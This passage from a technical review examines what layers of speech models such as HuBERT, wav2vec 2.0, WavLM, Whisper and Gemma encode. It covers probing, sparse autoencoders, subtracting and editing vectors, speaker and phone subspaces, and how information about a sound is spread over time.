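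Their speaker probe also improved towards the later layers, whereas other studies have found speaker information in the early ones. Probing individual frames may explain part of the disagreement. Attention adds information from the rest of the recording to each frame, so a per-frame probe may improve with depth even if the later layers as a whole contain no more speaker information.

The best-scoring layer means little when all layers score about the same. In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, the boundaries between phones were easiest to find at layer 4 of HuBERT and layer 1 of wav2vec 2.0, but all twelve layers scored between about 0.73 and 0.79. Pitch in hertz was more clearly localized, scoring best at layer 1 in both models. Probes could decode whether a pitch was high or low for the speaker from almost every layer, with slightly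 better scores at layer 5 in wav2vec 2.0 and layer 7 in HuBERT. Even within one model, the best layer for pitch therefore depends on which description of pitch the probe has to predict.

### Grammar and meaning in minimal pairs

A minimal pair consists of two sentences that differ in one word or word ending, where only one of them is acceptable. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-wise Minimal Pair Probing Reveals Contextual Grammatical-Conceptual Hierarchy in Speech Representations*, converted 116,300 written pairs into speech with a single synthetic voice. The pairs cover 67 grammatical tasks and 4 conceptual ones, which fall into four levels:

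| Level | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Mark figured out that most governments appreciate Steve. | Mark figured out who most governments appreciate Steve. |
| Grammar that depends on meaning | Even Suzanne has really joked around. | Even Suzanne has ever joked around. |
| Word endings | The hospital appreciates Claire. | The hospitals appreciates Claire. |
| Concepts | A kettle is used for boiling. | A hammer is used for boiling. |

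For each layer of 16 encoders, He and colleagues averaged all the frames of each sentence and trained a linear probe on the averages to predict whether the sentence was acceptable. Random guessing would be right half the time. The encoders came from self-supervised models, speech recognizers, the audio-language models Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio, and the compression network EnCodec.

Every model encoded grammar better than concepts except EnCodec, which stayed near chance. Self-supervised models reached over 90 percent on syntax and on grammar that depends on meaning, 80 to 90 percent on word endings, and only about 60 percent on concepts. They matched or beat the speech recognizers at every level, although they were trained without text.

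Syntax became decodable from the lower-middle layers and usually peaked in the upper-middle ones. Word endings became decodable later, often only in the last few layers, and concepts were only weakly decodable at every layer. This fits poorly with a simple-to-abstract order, in which a plural "s" should become decodable before a rule that links distant parts of a sentence. In self-supervised models, accuracy dropped sharply in the final layers. In Whisper and the audio-language encoders, it held steady or kept rising, as the training-target account predicts.

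He et al. argue that minimal pairs force a probe to rely on the grammatical rule. This argument is stronger for comparing the probabilities a language model gives to two sentences than for training a classifier. In the syntax example, a probe trained on many pairs of the same type could do well by detecting the word "who". Detecting "kettle" would be less useful if the word also appears in unacceptable sentences. Some of the gap between grammar and concepts, and some of the early rise of syntax, may therefore reflect how often a single word is enough to tell which sentence is acceptable.

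The baselines are consistent with this concern. Untrained encoders scored above chance on syntax and on grammar that depends on meaning, but near chance on concepts, so some of the grammatical contrasts are audible without any learning. He and colleagues adjust for this with a selection score:

selection = trained accuracy × (1 + (0.5 − untrained accuracy) / 0.5)

A layer with 90 percent accuracy gets an adjusted score of 0.72 if the untrained network already reaches 60 percent. After the adjustment, the self-supervised models still peaked in the upper-middle layers. The researchers also replaced the vectors with random ones, and accuracy fell to chance. This control can't rule out a word-spotting probe, because such a probe would also fall to chance on random vectors, which contain no information about words.

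Averaging frames across the whole sentence worked better than taking any single frame, whereas in the experiments on isolated words the central frame did as well as the average. When He and colleagues probed single frames around the word that distinguished the sentences being compared, accuracy on grammar in self-supervised models was highest about 500 to 600 milliseconds before that word began. In Whisper and the Qwen encoders, it was highest around the word's onset or shortly after. A probe placed only on the word itself would therefore miss some of the evidence. The early peak doesn't show that the models predict the word, because all these encoders have access to the whole recording.

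### A language model without an audio encoder

Gemma-4 12B, a language model without a separate speech encoder, cuts the recording into 40-millisecond frames and converts each frame into a vector of 3,840 numbers with a single linear step. The model therefore combines information across frames only in its 48 layers.

*Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues, 2026) trains linear probes on the model's input vectors and all 48 of its layers, using 4,620 recordings of read English sentences. It tests each probe on speakers absent from the probe's training data, except when the task is to identify speakers. It also lists the range of layers around each peak that score at least 95 percent of the peak score.

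| Property | Peak layer | Score at the peak | Layers near the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 4 | R² 0.93 | 3–4 |
| Energy | 5 | R² 0.94 | 2–7 |
| Speaker identity | 6 | 99.7% accuracy | 3–8 |
| Voicing (whether the vocal folds vibrate) | 7 | F1 0.87 | 2–13 |
| Speaker's gender | 8 | F1 0.998 | 1–33 |
| Dialect region | 10 | F1 0.25 | 8–10 |
| Phone, 57 classes | 11 | F1 0.65 | 8–11 |
| Start of a word | 11 | F1 0.76 | 8–12 |

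Acoustic properties peaked first, then most speaker properties, then phones and word starts. The layer ranges overlap so much that they support only this coarse order. Gender can be decoded nearly as well at layer 1 as at layer 33, so its peak at layer 8 is not meaningful. The range for phones includes layer 8, where phone similarity peaked, so the two kinds of measurement are compatible.

Word starts usually coincide with a change of phone, so a probe might detect only that change. Rahul and colleagues therefore trained another probe to separate word starts from phone changes inside words. It reached an F1 of 0.85, again at layer 11. The probe could still have relied on stress or on sounds that tend to begin English words, so the model may not represent words as such.

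Deeper in the network, the phone score dropped to 0.13 by layer 24, and accuracy on speaker identity dropped from 99.7 to 1.6 percent, but gender was as decodable at the last layer as at its peak. Rahul and colleagues gave the model only audio, because a text instruction could have altered the audio vectors. The later layers might keep different information if the model were asked a question about the recording.

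In Gemma, as in dedicated encoders, pitch peaks at an earlier layer than phones. In second-round HuBERT, pitch in hertz was most decodable at layer 1 and phonemes at layer 9. Gemma's phone peak is at a similar layer number, but this is less than a quarter of the way up the model, while HuBERT's phoneme peak is three quarters of the way up. Identifying phones may take a certain number of processing steps, with Gemma's remaining layers used for language. Two models are too few to establish this, especially as HuBERT can use sound from both sides of a frame and Gemma only what came before.

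### Dropped consonants: the sound or the word?

When a speaker of African American English drops the [t] of "test", a layer could represent the sounds the speaker made, the full form of the word, or both. *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* tests for each with 6,760 words from interviews in Washington, DC, and Detroit. About half of the words had lost their final consonant, according to an automatic aligner that chose between the full and the reduced pronunciation.

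To test for the sounds, the researchers averaged the frames of the consonant cluster and trained probes to tell reduced words from full ones. Accuracy was typically 70 to 80 percent, compared with 46 to 53 percent for shuffled labels. In Whisper, accuracy rose with depth and then levelled off, while in wav2vec 2.0 it had two separate peaks. The probes also did well given only the frames of the first consonant, and improved when given more of it, so the missing consonant evidently affects the vectors of its neighbour.

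The test for the full form used words that end in "nt" or "nd". The researchers trained a probe on the [n] of reduced words, where the speaker had dropped the [t] or [d], to predict which consonant belonged there. They then tested it on words pronounced in full. Accuracy peaked at layer 9 in both models, at 93.5 percent for wav2vec 2.0 and 95 percent for Whisper.

The models therefore contain information about both the pronunciation of a reduced word and its full form. In wav2vec 2.0, the pronunciation is easiest to read at layer 5 and the full form at layer 9, which is consistent with a progression from sounds to words. The study interprets the high scores on the full form as evidence that the models treat a reduced word as a variant of its full form and retain cues to the lost consonant.

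The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong. The researchers separated training and test data by speaker, but they don't describe separating them by word. These layers are known to encode word identity, so a probe that has learned to recognize "want" and "hand" can classify them correctly even if the layers encode no trace of a [t] or [d]. Testing the probe on words absent from its training data would help show whether it detects the consonants or only recognizes the words.

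The gap between the two accuracies is also hard to interpret. The study attributes the lower score for pronunciation to reduced and full forms having similar vectors in the models, but aligner errors would also lower that score. The aligner had to detect from the audio whether a speaker had dropped a consonant, whereas the "nt" and "nd" labels came from a dictionary.

### How researchers train a sparse autoencoder

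Probes can only find concepts that researchers have labelled, but sparse autoencoders learn features without labels. Researchers use them because a layer of 768 numbers may represent far more than 768 concepts if only a few occur at once. Each number would then respond to several unrelated concepts.

For a layer vector x, the network computes a longer vector f of feature activations and uses it to reconstruct x:

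f = σ(W₁x + b₁)
x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimize the squared distance between x and its reconstruction x̂. The function σ sets most activations to zero. Without that restriction, the network could copy x through its many features even if none of them represented anything in particular. Each column of W₂ is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction when active.

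In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder for each of the 12 encoder layers in both Whisper-small and HuBERT Base. Each autoencoder has 6,144 features, eight times the width of the layer, with an average of 50 active per frame. They were trained on about 2,800 hours of audio, roughly 40 percent speech, 45 percent music and 15 percent other sounds.

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its input well without learning meaningful features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested four designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features while explaining about 71 percent of the variation. On real models, autoencoders with partly random features scored almost as well as fully trained ones, for example 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability. *Automated Interpretability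 Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that sparse autoencoders often get similar interpretability scores whether the underlying text model is trained or untrained. Sparse autoencoder results therefore need to be compared with baselines from untrained models, as Chrupała and colleagues concluded for probes.

Another check is to train the autoencoder twice from different random starting points. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) finds that features without a counterpart in the other run are often interpretable, so a single run misses some interpretable features. Aparin and colleagues count two features as the same if the frames where both are active make up more than half of the frames where either is. They report that over 50 percent of features recur. In HuBERT, 70 percent recur at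 layer 10 and 51 percent at layer 12, but only 29 percent recur at layer 4 and 7 percent at layer 1, so claims about individual features in the early layers need particular caution.

### Speech, music and sound features in Whisper and HuBERT

Aparin and colleagues compared how often each feature was active in speech, music and other sounds. They measured both the share of frames in which a feature was active and the share of recordings in which it was active at least once. They counted a feature as specialized if its share in one domain exceeded its share in each of the others by a set margin.

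In Whisper, music features were the largest group at the clip level, at 20 to 28 percent, and peaked around layer 5. Speech features peaked at about 13 percent in the middle layers and fell to a few percent by layer 7. But at the frame level, the share of speech features rose from about 2 percent in layer 6 to about 3.5 percent in layer 7. Aparin and colleagues suggest that some layers encode speech more locally, frame by frame.

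The two counts can diverge because they include different features. A feature that responds to [s] might be active in only 5 percent of speech frames but in nearly every speech clip and few music clips. It would count as a clear speech feature at the clip level but barely qualify at the frame level. Another feature might respond to voices in general and be active in 40 percent of speech frames and 10 percent of music frames. Nearly every speech or music clip would activate it at least once, so it would count only at the frame level. A shift from one count to the other therefore shows a change in how features are spread over time, which can happen without a change in the total amount of speech information.

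Music features may have been so common partly because music was the largest part of the training mix. Both autoencoders used the same mix, so it can't explain the differences between the two models. HuBERT had more speech features than Whisper at the clip level and fewer at the frame level. Features specific to other sounds were nearly absent in HuBERT and rare in Whisper, mostly because features that responded to such sounds also responded to music.

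Some individual features matched recognizable categories. A feature at layer 4 of HuBERT detected whispering with an F1 of 0.6, and others in layers 1 to 6 responded to laughter. Two features at layer 11 marked the beginning and end of speech. Aparin and colleagues also assigned phonemes to features in the last layer and reported accuracies of 0.92 for Whisper and 0.89 for HuBERT. They counted a frame as correct if any active feature had the right phoneme, which is a generous rule when about 50 features are active at once.

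Most concepts were spread over many features. Aparin and colleagues removed features from HuBERT's last layer in order of their importance for recognizing the spoken letter "A". A probe could no longer recognize the letter after they had removed 1,152 features, or 19 percent, while recognition of the other vowels did not decline until they had removed more than 27 percent. With a probe whose training penalized large weights, removing 160 to 400 features was enough. How widely a concept seems to be spread depends on the probe as well as the layer.

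*Disentangling Linguistic and Paralinguistic Information with Routed Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addresses this overlap by separating features during training rather than sorting them afterward. In its autoencoders for WavLM and another speech encoder, SPEAR, one group of features is meant to hold linguistic information and the other paralinguistic information, such as the speaker's voice and emotion.

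Aparin and colleagues also used the features to steer Whisper, which sometimes transcribes speech where there is none. They selected the 100 features that best predicted this error and shifted their activations in the opposite direction. The share of non-speech clips that Whisper classified as speech fell from 37 to 11 percent, averaged over three datasets, while the word error rate on real speech rose from 5.1 to 5.5 percent. Tripling the shift nearly eliminated false detections but raised the word error rate to 98.4 percent.

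Part of the benefit came from inserting the autoencoder. On one dataset, replacing Whisper's vectors with their reconstructions, without any shift, reduced the rate of false detections from 51 to 36 percent. A simpler method that added a single direction, the average difference between clips with and without the error, reduced the rate to about 22 percent across the three datasets.

The result doesn't show where in Whisper the distinction between speech and non-speech arises, which would require a comparison across layers. Aparin and colleagues also identify the layer they steered as the eighth encoder layer in one place and the last in another.

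## Subtracting and editing information in a layer's vectors

A probe that predicts the right word from a single vector may only be using information about sounds, because a word's phonemes almost always identify it. Researchers can test this by removing phoneme information from the stored vectors and retraining the probe. They can also add information to the vectors and pass them to a vocoder, a network that generates a waveform, to hear what has changed.

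Because these experiments edit stored vectors, later layers don't receive the edited versions. The experiments therefore can't show whether the model uses the information.

### Subtracting the phonemes

Residualization removes a concept by subtracting the average vector for each of its values. Suppose a layer had only two numbers per frame, and a researcher took one frame from the vowel of each of four words:

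| Word | Vowel | Vector | Average for the vowel | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | [æ] | (6, 1) | (5, 1) | (1, 0) |
| bag | [æ] | (4, 1) | (5, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| kit | [ɪ] | (2, 5) | (2, 4) | (0, 1) |
| big | [ɪ] | (2, 3) | (2, 4) | (0, −1) |

Before the subtraction, the first number alone separates the two vowels. Afterwards, both vowels average (0, 0) and no straight line separates them, so a linear probe can no longer identify the vowel. The four residuals still differ, so a probe can still identify the word. If the layer had encoded only the vowel, both [æ] frames would have been (5, 1) and both their residuals (0, 0), making "cat" indistinguishable from "bag".

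The remaining difference between "cat" and "bag" might come from the consonants around the vowel. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* that frames carry information about neighboring phonemes. A stricter test therefore subtracts the average for each triphone, a phoneme together with the ones before and after it.

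In *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, Huo and Dunbar (2026) ran both tests on the 12-layer versions of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, using about five hours of English audiobooks containing 8,217 different words. When a triphone covered a whole word, as [kæt] does in "cat", they left those frames out of the average and used frames from longer words such as "scatter", because otherwise they would have subtracted the word along with its sounds.

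The probe predicted the word from a single frame. Its accuracy peaked at somewhat more than 90 percent in layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT and layers 7 and 8 of wav2vec 2.0. Subtracting phonemes did not change this overall pattern. Subtracting triphones lowered accuracy substantially in the other layers. In the four peak layers, accuracy dropped sharply for words of three to six phonemes but stayed well above two baselines. The first baseline, always guessing the most common word of the right length, would be correct for 14.9 percent of three-phoneme words and at most 0.4 percent of words with four to six phonemes. The second, guessing the most common word for each triphone, would be correct 50.3 percent of the time.

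The subtraction did not completely remove phoneme information. In the four peak layers, a linear probe's accuracy on phonemes fell from 84–87 percent to 27–28 percent, while always guessing the most common phoneme would score 11.6 percent. In the last two layers of wav2vec 2.0, accuracy was still 60 and 51 percent. At the output of HuBERT's convolutional layers, it rose from 46 to 78 percent.

A rise is possible because the researcher must know a frame's phoneme to subtract the right average. If that average is slightly wrong, every frame of the phoneme keeps the same small offset, which a probe can learn to recognize. Huo and Dunbar trace much of the leftover information to the frames they had excluded, which for single phonemes come from words such as "a". When they included those frames, phoneme accuracy fell below 16 percent in layers 1 to 10 of both models. The worst failures are outside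 the layers that support the main claim, so they barely weaken it.

How the researchers divided the data matters more. They used five-fold cross-validation, training the probe on four fifths of the data and testing it on the rest, with a different fifth held out each time. They do not say whether all the frames of one spoken word stayed in the same fold. If the frames were split across folds, the probe could have succeeded on rare words by matching test frames to neighbouring training frames from the same recording.

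Huo and Dunbar limited the triphone test to three phonemes because longer sequences are too rare to average reliably. A layer that stored five or six phonemes in a row could therefore pass the test without representing the word as a unit. The results still rule out the simplest explanation, that word probes read only the current phoneme and its immediate neighbours.

Subtracting phonemes also helped with word discovery, the task of finding recurring words in speech without a transcript. Huo and Dunbar used HuBERT's layer 9 to cut recordings into word-like stretches, then grouped the stretches into clusters. They measured how much the phonemes differed between members of a cluster, on a scale where 0 means identical. With previously published settings, subtracting phonemes reduced this distance from 0.508 to 0.463, while subtracting triphones raised it to 0.556. Neighbouring phonemes help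 show where words begin and end, which may be why removing them increased the distance. The method needs correct phoneme labels, which a real system wouldn't have, so the gain mainly shows that phoneme information can obscure word information in the unedited vectors.

### Similar sounds and similar meanings

*Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic* (Choi, Pasad and colleagues, 2024) compared pairs of words that sound alike, such as "dog" and "dig", with pairs of near-synonyms, such as "dog" and "puppy". It measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In every layer of six models, words that sounded alike had more similar vectors than near-synonyms did. Near-synonyms were still more similar than random pairs, and the layers that did best on sound also did best on meaning.

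Huo and Dunbar object that cosine similarity weights all dimensions equally, so irrelevant ones can obscure information. Suppose two synonyms had identical values in 20 of a layer's 768 dimensions and unrelated values in the rest. Their cosine similarity would be only about 0.03, but a probe could learn to use only those 20 dimensions. Choi and colleagues themselves make a similar distinction between whether a layer contains information and how far apart its vectors are.

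The inputs differed too. For most of their analyses, Choi and colleagues gave the model each word cut out of its recording, without the surrounding sentence. Their result therefore provides little evidence about information that a model gets from context.

Both findings can be true. Sound accounts for more of the distance between word vectors than meaning does, and some layers also contain word information that local phonemes don't explain. Neither experiment shows that these layers represent what words mean. Huo and Dunbar's probe only had to tell words apart, and it could have done so equally well with an arbitrary code for each word.

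High scores on tasks that seem to require understanding don't settle the question either. Choi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the intent of spoken commands from a list of the words in each command, with no information about meaning. It matched or beat classifiers built on the speech models in almost every test and was 100 percent accurate on the standard version of one widely used dataset.

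Information that separates words need not correspond neatly to phonemes or grammar. In *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models*, Gauthier, Breiss and colleagues (2025) trained a linear projection of each wav2vec 2.0 layer to bring frames of the same word together and push different words apart. They then subtracted the vector for "shirt" from the vector for "shirts", added the difference to "cheese", and checked how close the result came to "cheeses" among 334,008 spoken words. This worked best around layers 8 and 9.

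In the projected vectors, the same difference worked almost as well for verbs ("own" and "owns") as for nouns. Switching between nouns and verbs worsened the average rank of the correct answer by 7 places, compared with 35 in the original vectors. The difference also carried over between endings pronounced [z] and [s], and even to "beside" and "besides", where the final sound is not a plural or verb ending. When applied to "bay", it favoured "bays", which follows the regular English sound pattern, over "base". The projection shows that telling words apart doesn't require much of this phonetic and grammatical detail, but because the researchers trained it themselves, it doesn't show that wav2vec 2.0 discards the detail in its own processing.

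### Arithmetic with speech sounds

The sounds [b] and [p] differ in voicing, because the vocal folds vibrate for [b]. The same is true of [d] and [t]. If a layer represents voicing as a direction, the step from [t] to [d] should also lead from [p] to [b]:

[b] ≈ [d] − [t] + [p]

Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested such equations in *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]*. They used a database of phonetic features to find every set of four phones with matching differences, and averaged the frames of each phone into one vector. An equation counted as successful if its average cosine similarities fell in this order:

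[b] and a different phone < [b] and the computed vector < [b] and another [b]

The researchers also required that the 99 percent confidence intervals of neighbouring terms not overlap. They tested 236 sets of phones from TIMIT, a collection of read English sentences, and 468 from VoxAngeles, which contains words from 95 other languages. The table gives success rates for the 24-layer models and two hand-designed descriptions of sound, including MFCC, a compact summary of the spectrum's shape.

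| Representation | Best layer | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT Large | Last | 94% | 45% |
| WavLM Large | Last | 92% | 93% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | Middle | 61% | 39% |
| MFCC | n/a | 19% | 19% |
| Mel spectrogram | n/a | 0% | 0% |

About two thirds of the sets from other languages included a phone absent from the English data. WavLM's success on them suggests that its directions represent general properties of speech sounds rather than a list of English phones. HuBERT's success rate fell by half on the same test. WavLM's training data included spontaneous speech as well as audiobooks, but the models differ in other ways, and Choi and colleagues say they can't isolate the cause.

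The criterion is fairly lenient. The computed vector has to be closer to [b] than a random phone is, but it doesn't have to be closer than [p], which already resembles [b]. Some equations could therefore succeed partly because their starting point was close to the answer. The gap between the models and MFCC also depends on how the audio is processed. Cutting out each phone before computing the MFCCs raised the MFCC success rate on English from 19 to 67 percent, above that of wav2vec 2.0.

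A second test avoids the problem with the starting point by checking whether the difference [b] − [p] resembles [d] − [t] more than it resembles a mismatched difference. The speech models again did better than the hand-designed descriptions, but their scores typically peaked in intermediate layers, not the last one. The directions are therefore well supported, but the layer where they are clearest depends on the test.

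In WavLM, the success rate for vowels reached a local peak in the first ten layers. The rate for consonants peaked locally between layers 10 and 20, and in English it also had an earlier peak. Both rates were highest at the last layer. Choi and colleagues suggest that consonants require more context because their cues extend into neighbouring sounds, whereas listeners can identify a vowel largely from its own sound. Consistent with this, cutting phones out of their recordings reduced the speech models' success.

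### Turning edited vectors back into sound

A direction might fit the arithmetic without corresponding to anything audible. To check this, Choi and colleagues trained a vocoder to generate speech from WavLM's last layer. They computed a voicing vector v by subtracting the average vector of all voiceless consonants from that of all voiced ones. They then added λv to the frames of a single phone, where λ sets the strength of the edit, and generated the sound.

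Adding the voicing vector to a [b] made vocal fold vibration start earlier. A large λ extended the vibration into the lip closure, and a negative λ delayed it. A vector for lip rounding lowered the resonances of the vowel [i], as lip rounding normally does, even though English has no rounded version of that vowel. Across 3,000 edited recordings per feature, with λ between −5 and 5, the vectors for all eight features tested changed the sound in the direction predicted by phonetics. The changes were gradual, so the layer represents degrees of voicing as well as the distinction between voiced and voiceless. Vectors computed from MFCCs had little or no such effect, despite their high score in one version of the arithmetic test.

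The averages need to include many different phones. Vectors based on one pair, such as [b] and [p], had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the full voicing vector, probably because paired phones often differ in several ways. The formula in the paper's title therefore illustrates the principle well but is a poor way to find the direction.

The vocoder is a separate network that the researchers trained on this layer's vectors, and they didn't measure whether adding the voicing vector changed WavLM's own predictions. The vocoder may also make unnatural inputs sound more natural, and all the results come from one vocoder design.

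### Separating the speaker from the phones

A speaker's identity stays the same while the phones change, so a model could represent the two in separate groups of directions, or subspaces. In *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023) found this in models that learn by predicting upcoming frames. They averaged all the frames of each speaker, found the main directions in which those averages differed, and did the same for phones. The two sets of directions were close to orthogonal (at right angles).

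Liu and colleagues then removed the speaker directions. For a direction v of length 1, this replaces each vector z with

z′ = z − (z·v)v

which sets its component along v to zero. In their largest model, removing 40 directions increased a linear probe's errors in naming the speaker from 0.45 to 82.3 percent. Its errors on phones barely changed, from 25.2 to 25.4 percent. When the directions came from other speakers, removing them increased speaker errors to only 65.5 percent, so they transferred imperfectly.

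*Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (2024) extends the finding to transformer models. *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* reports it for wav2vec 2.0 models trained on English, French, Mandarin and Vietnamese, with only small variations across most layers. Phones and lexical tones were most separated for Mandarin speech, less for Vietnamese and least for Thai. The three languages rank in the same order by how independently tones and phones occur, which supports the idea that models separate properties that vary independently.

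Orthogonality alone doesn't show that a subspace holds all the information about a concept. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, therefore train probes both on a concept's subspace and on what remains after removing it. The table shows their results for layer 11 of HuBERT, using LEACE, a method designed to remove all linearly decodable information about a concept from the data it is fitted to. They fitted the subspaces on 40 speakers and tested them on 40 others.

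| Probe accuracy | Whole layer | Phone subspace only | Phone subspace removed | Speaker subspace only | Speaker subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones (guessing: 7.8%) | 87.8% | 82.6% | 29.6% | 11.7% | 87.5% |
| Speakers (guessing: 2.7%) | 79.9% | 5.7% | 78.8% | 48.9% | 54.4% |

The framework measures containment by how well a probe can read a concept inside its subspace (retention) and outside it (leakage). It measures disentanglement by how poorly a probe can read the other concept inside that subspace (purity) and how much removing the subspace damages the other concept (interference). The phone subspace does fairly well on all four measures. The speaker subspace is separate from phones but poorly contained, since a probe could still identify more than half of the speakers after the subspace was removed.

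Part of the problem is that 40 voices are a small sample. When Naowarat and colleagues fitted the speaker subspace to the same speakers they tested it on, removing it reduced speaker accuracy to chance. To reduce accuracy to 6.9 percent for new speakers, they had to fit the subspace to 1,172 voices and remove 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions. A subspace that large also contained enough phone information to identify phones with about 70 percent accuracy.

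The choice of method can also reverse the conclusion. When the researchers built the phone subspace from the weights of an ordinary linear probe, a probe restricted to that subspace reached 87.0 percent accuracy, but a new probe on the remaining dimensions still reached 85.6 percent. The layer evidently stores phone information redundantly, so the directions a probe uses are sufficient for reading phones but aren't the only ones that contain this information.

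Naowarat and colleagues could read speaker identity more accurately from HuBERT's early layers than from its later ones, both inside the speaker subspace and outside it. No layer had a well-contained speaker subspace. This matters for the claim that speaker identity belongs to the early layers, because a layer can be the best source of speaker information without holding it in a compact form.

### Editing the voice

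In *LinearVC*, Kamper, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025) used the separation to change a speaker's voice. They took vectors from layer 6 of the 24-layer WavLM, matched frames from one speaker with the most similar frames from another, and fitted a single matrix that maps the first set to the second. A vocoder then turned the mapped vectors into speech. The words survived almost intact, with a speech recognizer making errors on 4.9 percent of them, compared with 4.3 percent in the original recordings. The voice was convincing enough to give an automatic speaker verifier an error rate of 33.6 percent, where 50 percent would mean it couldn't tell converted speech from real recordings.

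Restricting the matrix to rotations and reflections preserved most of the effect. Shifting all the vectors by a constant changed the voice noticeably but did not make it sound much like the target speaker. The phones therefore seem to keep the same arrangement for every speaker, but its orientation varies from speaker to speaker.

To isolate that shared arrangement, Kamper and colleagues approximated each speaker's vectors X as a product, X ≈ CS. The content matrix C changes from frame to frame and is the same for all speakers, while S is fixed for each speaker. Sixteen content dimensions were enough for intelligible speech, but a convincing change of voice took about 100. *Factorized Self-Supervised Speech Tokenization* (2026) builds on this factorization to convert speech into discrete units and back.

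In *Interpreting Content and Speaker Characteristics in Factorised Self-Supervised Subspaces*, Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026) edited single dimensions of the two matrices. Loudness depended mostly on content. Editing one content dimension moved average intensity between 20 and 85 decibels, while the speaker dimension with the largest effect moved it only between 50 and 65.

Both matrices contained dimensions that changed pitch. The leading speaker dimension varied pitch between about 100 and 250 hertz and also changed whether the voice sounded male or female. A content dimension varied it between about 100 and 300 hertz by altering the speaking style, without affecting perceived gender. Changing both dimensions together gave a range of 70 to 340 hertz. Pitch therefore has more than one location even within one layer, because the layer stores a speaker's usual pitch separately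 from the rise and fall of pitch in a sentence.

A dimension's correlation with pitch was a poor predictor of how far editing it would shift pitch. The content dimension explained only 37.5 percent of the frame-to-frame variation in pitch, but editing it shifted pitch at least as far as editing the speaker dimension, which had a much stronger correlation. When Janse van Rensburg and colleagues pushed the content dimension far down in a low-pitched recording, the measured pitch suddenly rose instead of falling, because the vocoder added noise when given vectors unlike those in its training data. They judged by listening that moderate edits preserved quality, but they report no word error rates for the edited speech.

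### How much a concept shapes a layer

The reversed probe of Shen and colleagues, which they call an encoding probe, complements these edits. A concept's contribution is the increase in unexplained variance when the regression has to predict the layer's vectors without it:

unexplained variance = squared prediction errors / total squared variation

Suppose all the descriptions of the sound together leave 50 percent of a layer's variance unexplained. If the unexplained share rises to 60 percent without the phones and to 52 percent without the speaker's identity, the phones contribute 10 percentage points and the speaker's identity contributes 2.

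In wav2vec 2.0 Base, phones and acoustic measurements each contributed more than speaker identity, even though the speaker was easier to decode. Fine-tuning the model for speech recognition further reduced the speaker's contribution and increased that of phones in the upper layers. Fine-tuning it to identify speakers had a larger effect. In layers 9 to 12, speaker identity then accounted for nearly all the variance that the regression could explain, and phones for almost none. An ordinary probe could still identify phones from those layers with accuracy well above baseline, so one could not tell from its score alone that speaker identity had become so dominant there.

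Comparisons between concepts need care because a longer description can explain more. Shen and colleagues described each word with 100 numbers and the acoustics with 25. When they compressed the word description to 25 numbers, its contribution fell to 57 percent of its original size. Two descriptions that contain the same information can also both appear unimportant, because removing either one alone has little effect. It is safer to compare the same concept across models, such as before and after fine-tuning.

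A concept that makes a small contribution can still affect the model's output. The next layer multiplies its input by learned weights, and large weights can amplify a direction that accounts for very little of the variance. It is also possible for a direction that accounts for much of the variance to have almost no effect on the output. Shen and colleagues describe their method as observational, not causal.

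## How information about a sound is spread over time

A layer profile gives one number per layer, but each layer of a speech model produces a vector for every frame. Researchers therefore have to choose which frames to use, and their choice can change the shape of the profile.

Phones in English audiobooks last 84 milliseconds on average (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2024, *A predictive learning model can simulate temporal dynamics and context effects*), or about four frames of 20 milliseconds. The cues to neighbouring phones also overlap, which phoneticians call coarticulation. A speaker who says "pin" lets air into the nose before the vowel has ended, so the vowel's last frames already sound nasal. From the first transformer layer onward, attention can also copy information about the [n] to any other frame.

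### Has the information gone, or has it moved?

Suppose someone says "pin" in 240 milliseconds, and an aligner assigns frames 1 to 4 to [p], frames 5 to 8 to the vowel and frames 9 to 12 to [n]. At each layer, a researcher trains one probe per group of frames to predict the word's last consonant. The accuracies below are invented.

| Frames | Sound at that time | Layer 5 | Layer 10, information moved | Layer 10, information lost |
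|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | [p] | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 5–8 | Vowel | 40% | 80% | 20% |
| 9–12 | [n] | 80% | 50% | 50% |

In both versions of layer 10, accuracy on the frames of [n] falls from 80 to 50 percent. Only the vowel's frames show whether the model has lost the information or moved it. A profile that uses the middle third of each phone, as in the 2021 study of wav2vec 2.0, would include one or two of these 12 frames and could not distinguish the two cases.

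A speech recognizer can move information about a sound to frames far from where the sound occurred. Schmitt, Zeyer and colleagues (2024), in *The Conformer Encoder May Reverse the Time Dimension*, trained a recognizer whose encoder has 12 Conformer blocks, which combine attention with convolution. In 12 of 13 training runs with different random starting values, the encoder reversed the order of the recording, so that information about the first word ended up in the last frames. In two of those 12 runs, it also shuffled some segments.

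The reversal happened entirely within the tenth block. Each block normally adds its attention output to the frame's existing content, which keeps the frame tied to its own moment. On one example recording, the attention output in the tenth block had an average size of 60, compared with 23 for the existing content. The reversed information outweighed the original, and the normalization at the end of the block removed most of what remained of the original.

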